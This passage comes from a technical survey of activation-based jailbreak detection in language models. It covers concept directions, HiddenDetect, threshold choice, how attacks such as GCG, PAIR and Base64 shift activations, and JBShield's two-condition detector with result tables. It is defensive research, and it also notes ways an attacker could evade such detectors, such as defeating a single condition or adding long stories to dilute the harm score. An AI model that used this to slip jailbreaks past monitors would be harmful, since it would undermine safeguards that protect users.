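| Full correction | (2, 4) | 2.8 | 4 | Pass | 0.977 |

The singular vector gives more weight to the noisy first entry than the difference of means does, and the correction gives it less. All this assumes that the variances are known exactly. If the second entry varied much more among real prompts than in the contrast set, the correction would put its greatest weight on an unreliable entry.

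### How the methods compare on real activations

The correction can help a lot when the new texts resemble those used to compute the direction. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of $\lambda$ for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same datasets, the AUROC peaked at 0.96–0.98 with $\lambda$ near the average variance per dimension, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means.

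Logistic regression's advantage is less consistent on datasets it wasn't trained on. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on such datasets, it did best on high-stakes conversations and on role-played lies, though its AUROC on the role-played lies was only 0.706. The difference of means did best on another set of lies (AUROC 0.992) and on sycophancy (0.879). Marks and Tegmark trained both methods on one kind of true and false statement and tested them on others. The difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

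None of these three studies used jailbreaks, so they can only suggest what to expect. Unseen jailbreaks don't resemble the old prompts, so the plain difference of means is a reasonable starting point for catching them. Logistic regression or a corrected direction looks better for recognising known kinds of attack.

The difference of means also tends to be more stable than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits texts into halves by topic and compares the directions from each half. In all eleven comparisons, covering four models and texts in English, Hausa and Yoruba, the two difference-of-means directions agreed better than the two from logistic regression. In one English case, the cosine was 0.72 for the difference of means and 0.18 for logistic regression. However, the uncertainty intervals for four of the eleven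 differences include zero, and the comparisons used layers that favoured the difference of means.

The similarity between the methods' directions varies across studies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between logistic regression and the difference of means of 0.98–0.99 for compassion, and of 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty in two models. The lowest value came from the model whose honest and dishonest texts overlapped most. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies whether a model obeys the user or the system prompt, reports an average cosine of 0.07 between the same two methods. The corrected direction had a cosine of 0.02 with the difference of means and 0.30 with logistic regression, yet all three directions separated the two outcomes cleanly.

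A strong penalty pulls logistic regression towards the difference of means, so the penalty may explain part of this disagreement. Uneven variances could also explain it. If most of $m$ lies in a few very noisy dimensions, the correction moves nearly all the weight to other dimensions, and both directions can still work as scores.

Methods that detect about equally well can produce directions that differ in how much they affect the model. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements to make the model call them true. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions computed from statements about cities, the difference of means closed 77% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements, while logistic regression closed 13%. Similarly, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much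 as the difference of means. Neither study tested whether a weaker effect on the model makes the better detection directions easier to evade for an attacker who knows about the detector.

### A refusal vector built from words

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a detector for models that accept images as well as text, builds its direction from words in the model's vocabulary. The researchers first gave each model harmful prompts with images and listed the words that recurred in its refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable". They then multiplied the last token's activation at each layer by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and added any new refusal words among the top five to the list. They repeated this until few new ones appeared. The published list has 20 entries, including "illegal", "caution", "shame" and, less obviously, "Subject".

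The refusal vector $r$ has one entry per word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the words on the list and 0 for all others. With $W$ for the output matrix and $a_l$ for the last token's activation at layer $l$, the layer's score is a cosine:

$$F_l = \frac{r^\top W a_l}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert W a_l\rVert}$$

The numerator equals $(W^\top r)^\top a_l$, which is the dot product of the activation and the sum of the 20 words' output vectors. HiddenDetect therefore uses a direction in activation space, which it derives from the model's own output matrix.

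Jiang and colleagues still needed a small contrast set to choose the layers. They averaged $F_l$ over six unsafe prompts and over six safe ones, and computed the difference at each layer. The difference tended to rise in the middle layers and decline towards the end. They kept the range between the first and last layers where the difference exceeded its value at the final layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, this range was layers 16 to 29. A prompt's overall score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across the range.

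The researchers tested three models on two sets of text prompts (XSTest and FigTxt) and two sets of prompts with images (MM-SafetyBench and FigImg). The table gives AUROCs. Among the other methods, GradSafe, which uses the pattern of the model's gradients to detect harmful prompts, had the highest average AUROC.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe's average |
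|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

Performance depends heavily on which layers are used. In a separate comparison on FigImg, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, with all layers except the chosen ones.

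The highest scores, on MM-SafetyBench, probably overstate how well the method detects harm. The unsafe examples include harmful phrases rendered as images, while the safe ones come from MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, so the two groups differ in format as well as harm. XSTest is harder because it contains safe prompts that sound unsafe, and every model has a lower AUROC on it than on FigTxt or MM-SafetyBench. The six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers also include images of the same kinds as those in the two image tests, so the choice of layers was not independent of these attacks.

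HiddenDetect measures refusal rather than harm, so it relies on the earlier layers still showing some tendency to refuse even when a jailbreak succeeds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may not produce the expected pattern. They describe the threshold only as configurable and report no false-positive rates.

### Projection and cosine

With a direction $u$ of length 1, the three common scores are:

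- the raw projection, $u^\top a$
- the cosine, $u^\top a / \lVert a\rVert$
- the centred cosine, $u^\top(a-\mu_b)/\lVert a-\mu_b\rVert$, which subtracts the benign mean before measuring the angle

Scherbakov and colleagues use the plain cosine, and Zhang and colleagues the centred one. Subtracting the benign mean from a raw projection would lower every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Dividing by a length can change the ranking, because the length differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose that the benign mean is $(0, 10)$ and the direction is $(1, 0)$:

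| Activation | Raw projection | Cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.2, 10) | 0.2 | 0.02 | **1.00** |
| B: (3, 14) | **3.0** | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| C: (2, 6) | 2.0 | **0.32** | 0.45 |

Each score ranks a different prompt highest. B lies furthest along the direction. C has a smaller projection, but its activation is also shorter, so the projection makes up a larger share of its length. A is almost identical to the average benign prompt, but the tiny difference between them points exactly along the direction, and the centred cosine doesn't account for the size of that difference. This last problem is less likely in thousands of dimensions, where a random deviation is nearly at right angles to any given direction. It could still arise if benign prompts vary mainly along a few directions and the concept direction is close to one of them.

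The centred cosine works better than the plain cosine when all activations share a large component, like the 10 in this example. The shared component makes up most of the length of every activation and squeezes the plain cosines into a narrow range. Subtracting the mean removes it. Raw projections keep information about distance, but their scale depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma, so a raw-projection threshold set on one model would be meaningless in the other.

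Scores for different concepts in the same model can also be on different scales. To compare concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues subtract each concept's average score on a reference set and divide by the standard deviation. For a single direction, this changes the units of the scores but not their ranking.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold needs separate data because the direction is fitted to the prompts used to compute it. Each prompt's activation is part of its group's average, so it shifts the direction in a way that makes the groups look further apart than they are. In an extreme case, if two groups of 30 prompts have no real difference between them and their activations have 4,096 entries that vary independently with variance 1, the groups' average scores along the difference of means will be about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096/30} \approx 16.5$ standard deviations apart. A threshold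 halfway between them would classify all 60 prompts correctly but do no better than chance on new prompts. The entries of real activations are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes the detector look better than it is. If the layer or $\lambda$ is also chosen by a search, that search needs data separate from the final test.

Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest Youden's $J$ (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) on the same calibration prompts they used to compute the direction. A larger calibration set did not reliably help. On Mistral-7B, going from 10 prompts of each kind to 30 raised F1 on the PAIR attack from 0.18 to 0.86, but accuracy on hand-written jailbreaks fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.81 with 50.

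The alternative is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate and set the threshold from the scores of benign prompts. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of benign prompts fall below. Sadeghi and Becker do something similar in an experiment that steers a model towards saying "I don't know" on questions their probe flags. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the probe's scores on questions the model had answered correctly, which gives a false-positive rate of about 10%.

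The two rules can give very different thresholds. In the two-dimensional example, benign scores along the difference of means have a standard deviation of 0.92. If the scores are normally distributed, $J$ is highest at the halfway threshold of 1.12, which has a detection rate of 89% and a false-positive rate of 11%. A false-positive rate of 1% needs a threshold of 2.14, which lowers the detection rate to 54% and lets the prompt that scored 1.52 through. For a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them adversarial, the results would be:

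| Rule | Threshold | Adversarial prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest $J$ | 1.12 | 89 | about 11,200 |
| 1% false-positive rate | 2.14 | 54 | about 1,000 |

Youden's $J$ gives the two rates equal weight, no matter how rare attacks are. This makes sense for comparing detectors on balanced test sets, but few services could block 11% of their legitimate requests. The default cut-off of a logistic-regression probe, a probability of 0.5, has a similar weakness if the training groups were the same size.

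A deployed detector therefore needs a threshold that gives a fixed false-positive rate. Choosing this threshold requires no examples of attacks. A new jailbreak may lower the detection rate, but it doesn't change how many benign prompts the detector flags. Fixing the false-positive rate also makes differences between methods easier to see. In the example, correcting for covariance raises the AUROC only from 0.957 to 0.977, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it raises the detection rate from 54% to 69%.

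Setting a threshold for a fixed false-positive rate requires far more benign prompts than computing a direction does. With 30 benign prompts, the lowest measurable nonzero rate is 3.3%. With 1,000, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score gives an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The benign prompts must also resemble those the service receives. Bajwa and Poesio warn that thresholds don't carry over between datasets or between methods of computing the direction. If the service's benign prompts scored 0.5 higher than the calibration prompts in the example, the threshold of 2.14 would flag 3.7% of them instead of 1%. If adversarial scores rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, so the AUROC would not reveal the problem.

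## How adversarial prompts move the activations

A detector can catch a jailbreak its builders haven't seen only if the prompt changes the activations in a way that earlier jailbreaks did. Researchers disagree about what this shared change is, and some evidence suggests that the changes caused by different attacks have little in common.

### A weaker signal or a stronger rival

One account is that jailbreaks work by weakening the signal that would otherwise make the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues examined an optimised suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B. Adding it made harmful requests score about as low on the refusal direction as harmless ones, whereas a random suffix of the same length left their scores high. The attention heads that contribute most to this direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues,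 2025) cites a similar finding by Ball and colleagues that jailbreaks make a request register as less harmful in most models.

Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the harmfulness signal remains, and that the attack adds a second signal, the jailbreak concept, which overrides it and makes the model more likely to comply.

The difference matters for a detector. Suppose that two numbers describe an activation, one for how strongly it registers harm and one for how strongly it favours complying:

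| Prompt | Harm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 |
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 0 |
| Jailbreak that weakens the harm signal | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak that overrides the harm signal | 4 | 3 |

A detector that flags any prompt with a harm score above 2 catches the second jailbreak and misses the first.

Both accounts could be partly right, because they may describe different signals. If models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found, a successful jailbreak could weaken the refusal signal at the end of the template but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact a few tokens earlier.

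### Reading a direction as words

Zhang and colleagues support their account by translating directions into words. They apply the model's output matrix to a direction $v$, much as HiddenDetect applies it to an activation. With $w_t$ for the matrix's row for token $t$, the token's score is

$$\text{score}(t) = w_t^\top v$$

The top-scoring tokens are roughly the ones that adding $v$ to the final activation would make the model more likely to produce. This interpretation is only rough for a direction from an earlier layer, because it ignores the effect of the remaining layers. The top-scoring tokens also depend on the singular vector's sign, which is arbitrary, and the published algorithm includes no step for choosing it.

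For each attack, Zhang and colleagues computed two directions, one comparing the attack with benign prompts and the other comparing it with plain harmful requests. The table lists the words for these directions at layer 24 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues removed unreadable characters from the lists. The SAA attack combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search.

| Prompts | Compared with benign prompts | Compared with plain harmful requests |
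|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical | – |
| GCG | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| PAIR | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethica | yes, sure, Sure, Subject |
| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| DrAttack | caution, sorry, unfortunately, Sorry | sure, Sure, response, Response |
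| SAA | sure, Sure, sorry, assured | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT |
| Zulu | translate, sorry, transl, Translation | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated |
| Base64 | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received, reception |
| In-the-wild | understood, received, Received, hell | understood, Hello, received, interpreted |
| Puzzler | bekan, implement, pdata, erste | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |

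Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise harm in jailbreak prompts, but the middle column supports this only for some attacks. The word "caution" appears there for GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and DrAttack, as it does for plain harmful requests. SAA, Zulu and Base64 have "sorry" or "unfortunately" but not "caution", which suggests an approaching refusal more than a judgement about harm. Puzzler and the in-the-wild prompts have none of these words.

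The pattern is just as uneven in the other four models. Across all five models, 24 of the 45 lists contain a word related to warning, illegality or refusal. Such words appear in all five models for GCG and PAIR, in four for Zulu, in three each for AutoDAN and DrAttack, and in only one for each of the other four attacks. The in-the-wild prompts, for example, produce "illegal" and "unethical" in Llama3-8B but mostly greetings and acknowledgements in the other models.

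The harm signal may still be present when no warning word appears. The direction follows the largest difference between the groups, and for a Base64 prompt that may be the encoding rather than the harm. A weakened signal can also still produce a warning word, because the singular vector has length 1 however large or small the difference is. In the two-number example, the weakened jailbreak differs from the benign prompt by (1, 0) and the plain harmful request differs from it by (4, 0). Scaled to length 1, both differences give the same direction and therefore the same words. To tell the two accounts apart, one would have to measure how far jailbreaks lie along the original harmfulness direction.

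The right-hand column fits the override account for some attacks, since "sure", "yes" and "understood" all suggest compliance. Other entries describe the form of the attack, such as "character" for role-play and "translate" for Zulu. The entries for GCG are unintelligible, and the top one, "CHANT", also appears for SAA, Zulu and Puzzler, so it is probably an artefact of the method. The words give little reason to think that these attacks all add the same thing.

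Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the activations by adding the harmfulness direction and subtracting the jailbreak direction, which reduced the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%. This shows that the two directions together affect the model's behaviour. It doesn't show which account is right, because they added enough of the harmfulness direction to match the average gap between harmful and benign prompts, and that would be enough to restore a signal that the attack had erased.

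### Which concepts an optimised suffix shifts

Scherbakov and colleagues looked for changes across many concepts at once, using their 1,036 directions built from matched stories. They created GCG suffixes for 520 requests from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, in each of three models. They then read the activation at the last template token, before the model had produced any of its answer. For each concept direction $v$, they computed

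$$\Delta c = \cos(\bar a_{\text{plain}}, v) - \cos(\bar a_{\text{suffix}}, v)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over all the requests, without or with their suffixes. A positive value means that the suffixes moved the average towards the opposite of the concept.

In Qwen3-8B, the largest shift on AdvBench was 0.20, from refusing to generate child sexual abuse material towards generating it. The next largest shifts were from resisting hypothetical framing towards accepting it, from rejecting harmful requests in cipher towards fulfilling them, and from refusing help with biological weapons towards giving it. JailbreakBench had the same top five concepts in the same order. Gemma-2-9B had a similar list. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shifts were towards gaming a preference model and pursuing a proxy goal, and the top ten also included a shift from inclusive to exclusive design.

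These names don't literally describe the prompts. An optimised suffix contains no cipher and no hypothetical story, and most of the requests presumably have nothing to do with biological weapons. A simpler explanation for Qwen and Gemma is that many of these pairs contrast refusing with complying, so their directions overlap and shift together. The measurement also comes from the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. It therefore supports the view that suffixes weaken refusal, but is weaker evidence about whether the model still registers harm.

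Scherbakov and colleagues then tried to reverse the shift. At a layer about 80% of the way through each model, they took the five concepts that had moved most and added each concept's direction in turn to the last token's activation. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The table gives results for AdvBench at the greatest strength tested, where the added vector was half as long as the activation.

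| Model | Attack success without suffix | Attack success with suffix | Average harm score with suffix | After adding concept directions | After adding random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | 56.9% | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 38.1% | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The effect is large in Qwen, moderate in Llama and negligible in Gemma, where the attack seldom worked anyway. Under the same intervention, the models refused at most 0.6% of 100 benign requests, so the added directions did not simply force refusal regardless of content. The Qwen result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model still had information about harm that the suffix had stopped it from acting on. A low harm score can also come from a garbled answer, and even random directions lowered Qwen's score noticeably.

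The main limitation of $\Delta c$ for detection is that it compares two averages and gives no error rate for individual prompts. For example, if the average shift is 0.15 and scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the shift separates prompts with and without suffixes with an AUROC of about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 0.30, the AUROC is only 0.64. The comparison also leaves out benign prompts. A suffix that moves a harmful request towards compliance may well move it closer to the benign requests that the model answers, which would make a refusal direction less useful for telling the two apart.

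### Clusters of harmful, benign and jailbreak prompts

Several groups have mapped whole activations instead of measuring chosen directions. Gao and colleagues ran 32,507 prompts, including seven kinds of jailbreak, through Vicuna-7B. They plotted the last token's activations in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as closely as possible. Harmful and benign prompts overlapped in most layers. Successful jailbreaks lay mostly outside the region of the harmful prompts from the early layers on, and formed regions of their own.

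Gao and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement among earlier studies to small samples. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line on the map separated harmful from benign prompts at the first layer, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, no straight line separated the two groups, and about half of the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. Detectors calibrated on a few dozen examples may therefore be unreliable. But groups that overlap on a two-dimensional map can still be separable in the model's 4,096 dimensions, and Zou and colleagues did separate harmful from benign requests in another Vicuna model.

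Gao and colleagues propose that leaving the harmful region matters because the region has a "safety boundary" beyond which the model becomes less sensitive to harm. They pushed the activations of harmful prompts in random directions and measured how often the model refused. Without a push, the defence success rate was above 99%. In the first layer, it fell sharply once the push reached a length of 10 to 20, while deeper layers required longer pushes. But a large random push may simply disrupt the model's processing, so the drop is weak evidence for a boundary specific to harm.

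The defence by Gao and colleagues tests more directly whether jailbreaks succeed by leaving the harmful region. It pulls unusually large or small entries of the activation back towards their normal range, which returned the jailbreaks to that region. On 50 requests, this raised the share of GCG attacks that Vicuna-7B resisted from 4% to 100%, but the share of AutoDAN attacks only from 6% to 44%. Leaving the region thus seems to explain GCG's success better than AutoDAN's, although they had tuned the defence on a variant of GCG.

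Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, mapped the activations from nine attacks in three models with 7 billion parameters. They also found that jailbreaks form recognisable clusters in every layer, and they report that jailbreaks generally lie further from benign prompts than plain harmful requests do. The maps are poor evidence for the second claim because they were made with t-SNE, which preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances, as Gao and colleagues point out. The clusters may also reflect the form of the prompts more than their effect. GCG succeeded against these three models in at most 0.19% of attempts, so whatever distinguishes its prompts can't be what makes a jailbreak work.

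These maps are compatible with the finding that a suffix makes harmful requests look harmless on the refusal direction, because a prompt can lie close to the benign average on one direction and far from it on many others. For example, an attack that adds a hundred words of role-play also shifts the activations along many directions other than refusal.

### Separation from the early layers on

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreak and benign prompts layer by layer in eight models. At each layer, they stacked the activations of all tokens in all prompts into one three-dimensional array, used a decomposition to summarise each prompt in 20 numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. The classifier reliably separated the two kinds of prompt even in the early layers. This held for Llama and Mistral, and for Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

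Three of the models tested were base models, which have had no training to refuse, and one was a version of Llama whose safety training someone had disabled. A signal that appears in all of these can't depend on refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis interpret it as adversarial intent, but early layers mostly reflect wording. Nearly all their jailbreaks were role-play and persona prompts with a recognisable style, and none came from GCG or PAIR, so a good text filter might find the same prompts just as easily.

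They also tried skipping the layers where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. In the Llama model without safeguards, this blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 benign answers intact. However, they counted truncated and incoherent answers to jailbreaks as blocked, so the skipped layers may matter for producing any coherent answer to such a prompt. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that were not blocked were persona or role-play prompts that repeated their instructions throughout.

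Studies may disagree about which layers matter most because they measure different types of signal. The form of a prompt shows up in early layers. Most of the concept shifts that Scherbakov and colleagues measured peaked about 70–80% of the way through the model, and those concepts have more to do with how the model will respond.

### What one direction can catch

The most recent plots are evidence against a single trace common to all jailbreaks. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven families of jailbreak and four sets of benign prompts. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including the harmless but alarming-sounding ones in XSTest. Dang and colleagues note that the plots don't establish whether a shared direction exists. They used principal component analysis to keep the three directions with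 the greatest overall variation, and a direction that separates jailbreaks from benign prompts may not be among them.

Their comparison of defences includes InferAligner and CAST, which both change the model's activations with vectors computed in advance. On Llama-3.1-8B, InferAligner stopped 90% of AutoDAN attacks and CAST stopped 100%, but neither stopped any of the attacks that put the request in cipher. Steering a model is a different task from detecting an attack, but a detector that uses a fixed direction could also catch some kinds of attack and miss others.

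The prompts a direction detects should also depend on the signal it measures. A harmfulness direction should work best when the attack leaves the request in plain words, as an optimised suffix does, and less well when the attack rewrites the request. The detection rates of Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern. A refusal direction is better suited to plain harmful requests and failed attacks than to successful jailbreaks, and a jailbreak direction works better on attacks that resemble those used to build it.

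Even if jailbreaks form several clusters, one direction may still catch many of them. For each of $k$ families, take the vector of length 1 that points from the benign average to the family's average, and suppose that every two of these vectors have the same cosine $c$. The average of the $k$ vectors gives a shared direction, whose cosine with each family's own direction is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

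A new family that has cosine $c$ with every known family has cosine $c/r$ with the shared direction. For seven known families with $c = 0.5$, the shared direction keeps 76% of the distance between each known family and the benign prompts, and 66% of the distance for a new family. If the families are unrelated ($c = 0$), it keeps 38% for each known family and none for a new one.

The effect on detection can be large. Suppose that each family lies four standard deviations from the benign average along its own direction, that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and that the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rates would be:

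| Direction used | Unrelated families ($c = 0$) | Related families ($c = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| The family's own | 95% | 95% |
| Shared, known family | 21% | 76% |
| Shared, new family | 1% | 63% |

Ball and colleagues measured cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for the jailbreaks that worked on their models, close to the values in the right-hand column. But they measured relative to plain harmful requests, and the cosines relative to benign prompts could be higher if the requests remain recognisably harmful. The left-hand column may be the better guide for an attack that hides the request in a cipher or only hints at it, as Puzzler does.

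## Detecting jailbreaks with two concept directions

JBShield, a defence that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, detects jailbreaks with a harmfulness direction and a jailbreak direction. It flags a prompt only if the prompt's scores on both directions pass their thresholds. It requires both because the researchers think a jailbreak adds its own signal and leaves the harm signal in place. The conference awarded the published code its badge for reproduced results, which is a check on the computation but not on how the detector would do on new prompts.

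### From 90 prompts to a verdict

To calibrate the detector, Zhang and colleagues use 30 benign prompts, 30 plain harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks produced by the attack they want to detect. They record the last token's activation at every layer and then take four steps:

1. Choose the layer with the lowest average cosine similarity for each direction, using pairs of harmful and benign prompts for harmfulness and pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts for the jailbreak direction.
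2. Compute the harmfulness direction $v_h$ and the jailbreak direction $v_j$ as the leading singular vectors of the differences within these pairs.
3. Store two averages: the benign average $\mu_b$ at the harmfulness layer and the harmful average $\mu_h$ at the jailbreak layer.
4. Set two thresholds with Youden's $J$. $T_h$ is the value that best separates the 30 harmful prompts from the 30 benign ones, and $T_j$ the value that best separates the 30 jailbreaks from the 30 harmful prompts.

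Let $a(x)$ and $a'(x)$ be a new prompt's activations at the harmfulness layer and the jailbreak layer. The two scores are

$$s_h(x) = \cos\big(a(x)-\mu_b,\ v_h\big), \qquad s_j(x) = \cos\big(a'(x)-\mu_h,\ v_j\big)$$

and the detector flags $x$ if $s_h(x) \ge T_h$ and $s_j(x) \ge T_j$. Zhang and colleagues describe the scoring as a further singular value decomposition, but they apply it to a single difference vector, so it only scales that vector to length 1. Detection takes one pass of the prompt through the model, and the detector has to store only four vectors and two thresholds.

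The rule for choosing layers ignores how similar the prompts within each group are, so it can miss the layer that best separates the groups. Suppose that at one layer the average cosine is 0.50 between two harmful prompts and 0.45 between a harmful and a benign prompt. At another layer the figures are 0.95 and 0.70. The rule picks the first layer, although the groups are much more clearly separated at the second.

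### Why the detector has two conditions

The earlier two-number example, where the first number is harm and the second is compliance, also shows what each condition does. The benign average is (0, 0), the plain harmful average is (4, 0) and the jailbreak average is (4, 3). The harmfulness direction is therefore (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction is (0, 1). For simplicity, both thresholds are 0.5 and both directions come from the same layer.

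| Prompt | Activation | Harm score | Jailbreak score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.16 | No |
| Plain harmful request | (5, −1) | 0.98 | −0.71 | No |
| Harmless role-play | (0.5, 3) | 0.16 | 0.65 | No |
| Jailbreak | (3, 3) | 0.71 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Well-disguised jailbreak | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.71 | No |

The ordinary question deviates only slightly from the benign average, but that deviation happens to point towards harm, so its centred cosine is high. The jailbreak condition prevents a false alarm. The harm condition prevents one on the role-play, which resembles an attack in form but asks for nothing harmful. However, the harm condition also misses the well-disguised jailbreak, because that prompt's activation is close to the role-play's.

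Requiring both conditions lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. If 10% of benign prompts meet each condition, the detector flags at most 10% of them, and 1% if the two conditions are independent on benign prompts. If 95% of jailbreaks meet each condition, the detector catches between 90% and 95% of them, depending on how much the jailbreaks missed by each condition overlap. An attacker can also evade the detector by defeating only one condition.

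The effect of missing a jailbreak depends on which condition it fails to meet. If it fails the harm condition, the detector treats it as a harmless prompt in an unusual form. If it fails only the jailbreak condition, the detector treats it as a plain harmful request and leaves it to the model's own refusal training. That training may be enough for a plain harmful request, but a successful jailbreak gets past it.

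Some models can't be relied on to refuse even plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, without a defence, gave unsafe answers to 30% of the AdvBench requests they tested. When they used only the harmfulness half of JBShield and strengthened the harmfulness signal in the activations, the figure fell to zero. A service that wants to stop all harmful requests could similarly use the harm score alone, but it would lose the second condition's protection against false alarms. None of the published detection scores is for one condition alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

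The calibration doesn't guarantee that jailbreaks will pass the harm condition, because $T_h$ comes only from plain harmful and benign prompts. If a prompt's activation lies a distance $p$ from the benign average along the harmfulness direction and a distance $q$ perpendicular to that direction, its harm score is $p/\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$. With $p = 4$ and $q = 3$, the score is 0.80. If an attack adds a long story that raises $q$ to 12 but leaves $p$ unchanged, the score falls to 0.32, even though the model represents the prompt as equally harmful.

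### Results by model and attack

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector against nine attacks on five open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They drew 850 benign prompts from Alpaca and 850 harmful ones from AdvBench and Hex-PHI. For most attacks they had 850 jailbreaks per model, but only 520 for DrAttack and 50 for Puzzler, which rely on OpenAI's paid models. They calibrated a separate detector for every combination of model and attack, and tested it on equal numbers of jailbreak and benign prompts not used in calibration. The table gives accuracy followed by F1.

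| Attack | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| GCG | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| SAA | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
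| PAIR | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.88 | **0.77 / 0.86** |
| DrAttack | **0.82 / 0.80** | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Puzzler | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Zulu | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Base64 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

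Average accuracy is 0.95 and average F1 is 0.94. The lowest accuracy is 0.77, for PAIR on Llama-3-8B. For DrAttack on Mistral-7B, accuracy is 0.82 and F1 is only 0.80. Llama-2-7B has the lowest average accuracy (0.90) and Vicuna-13B the highest (0.99).

PAIR and the in-the-wild prompts are the hardest to detect, with average accuracies of 0.87 and 0.88. Both consist of readable text that varies a lot from one prompt to the next. A Base64 attack, however, uses the same instruction and encoding for every request, so 30 examples are enough to learn nearly everything about its form. This difference in how much the prompts vary probably explains much of the difference in accuracy between attacks.

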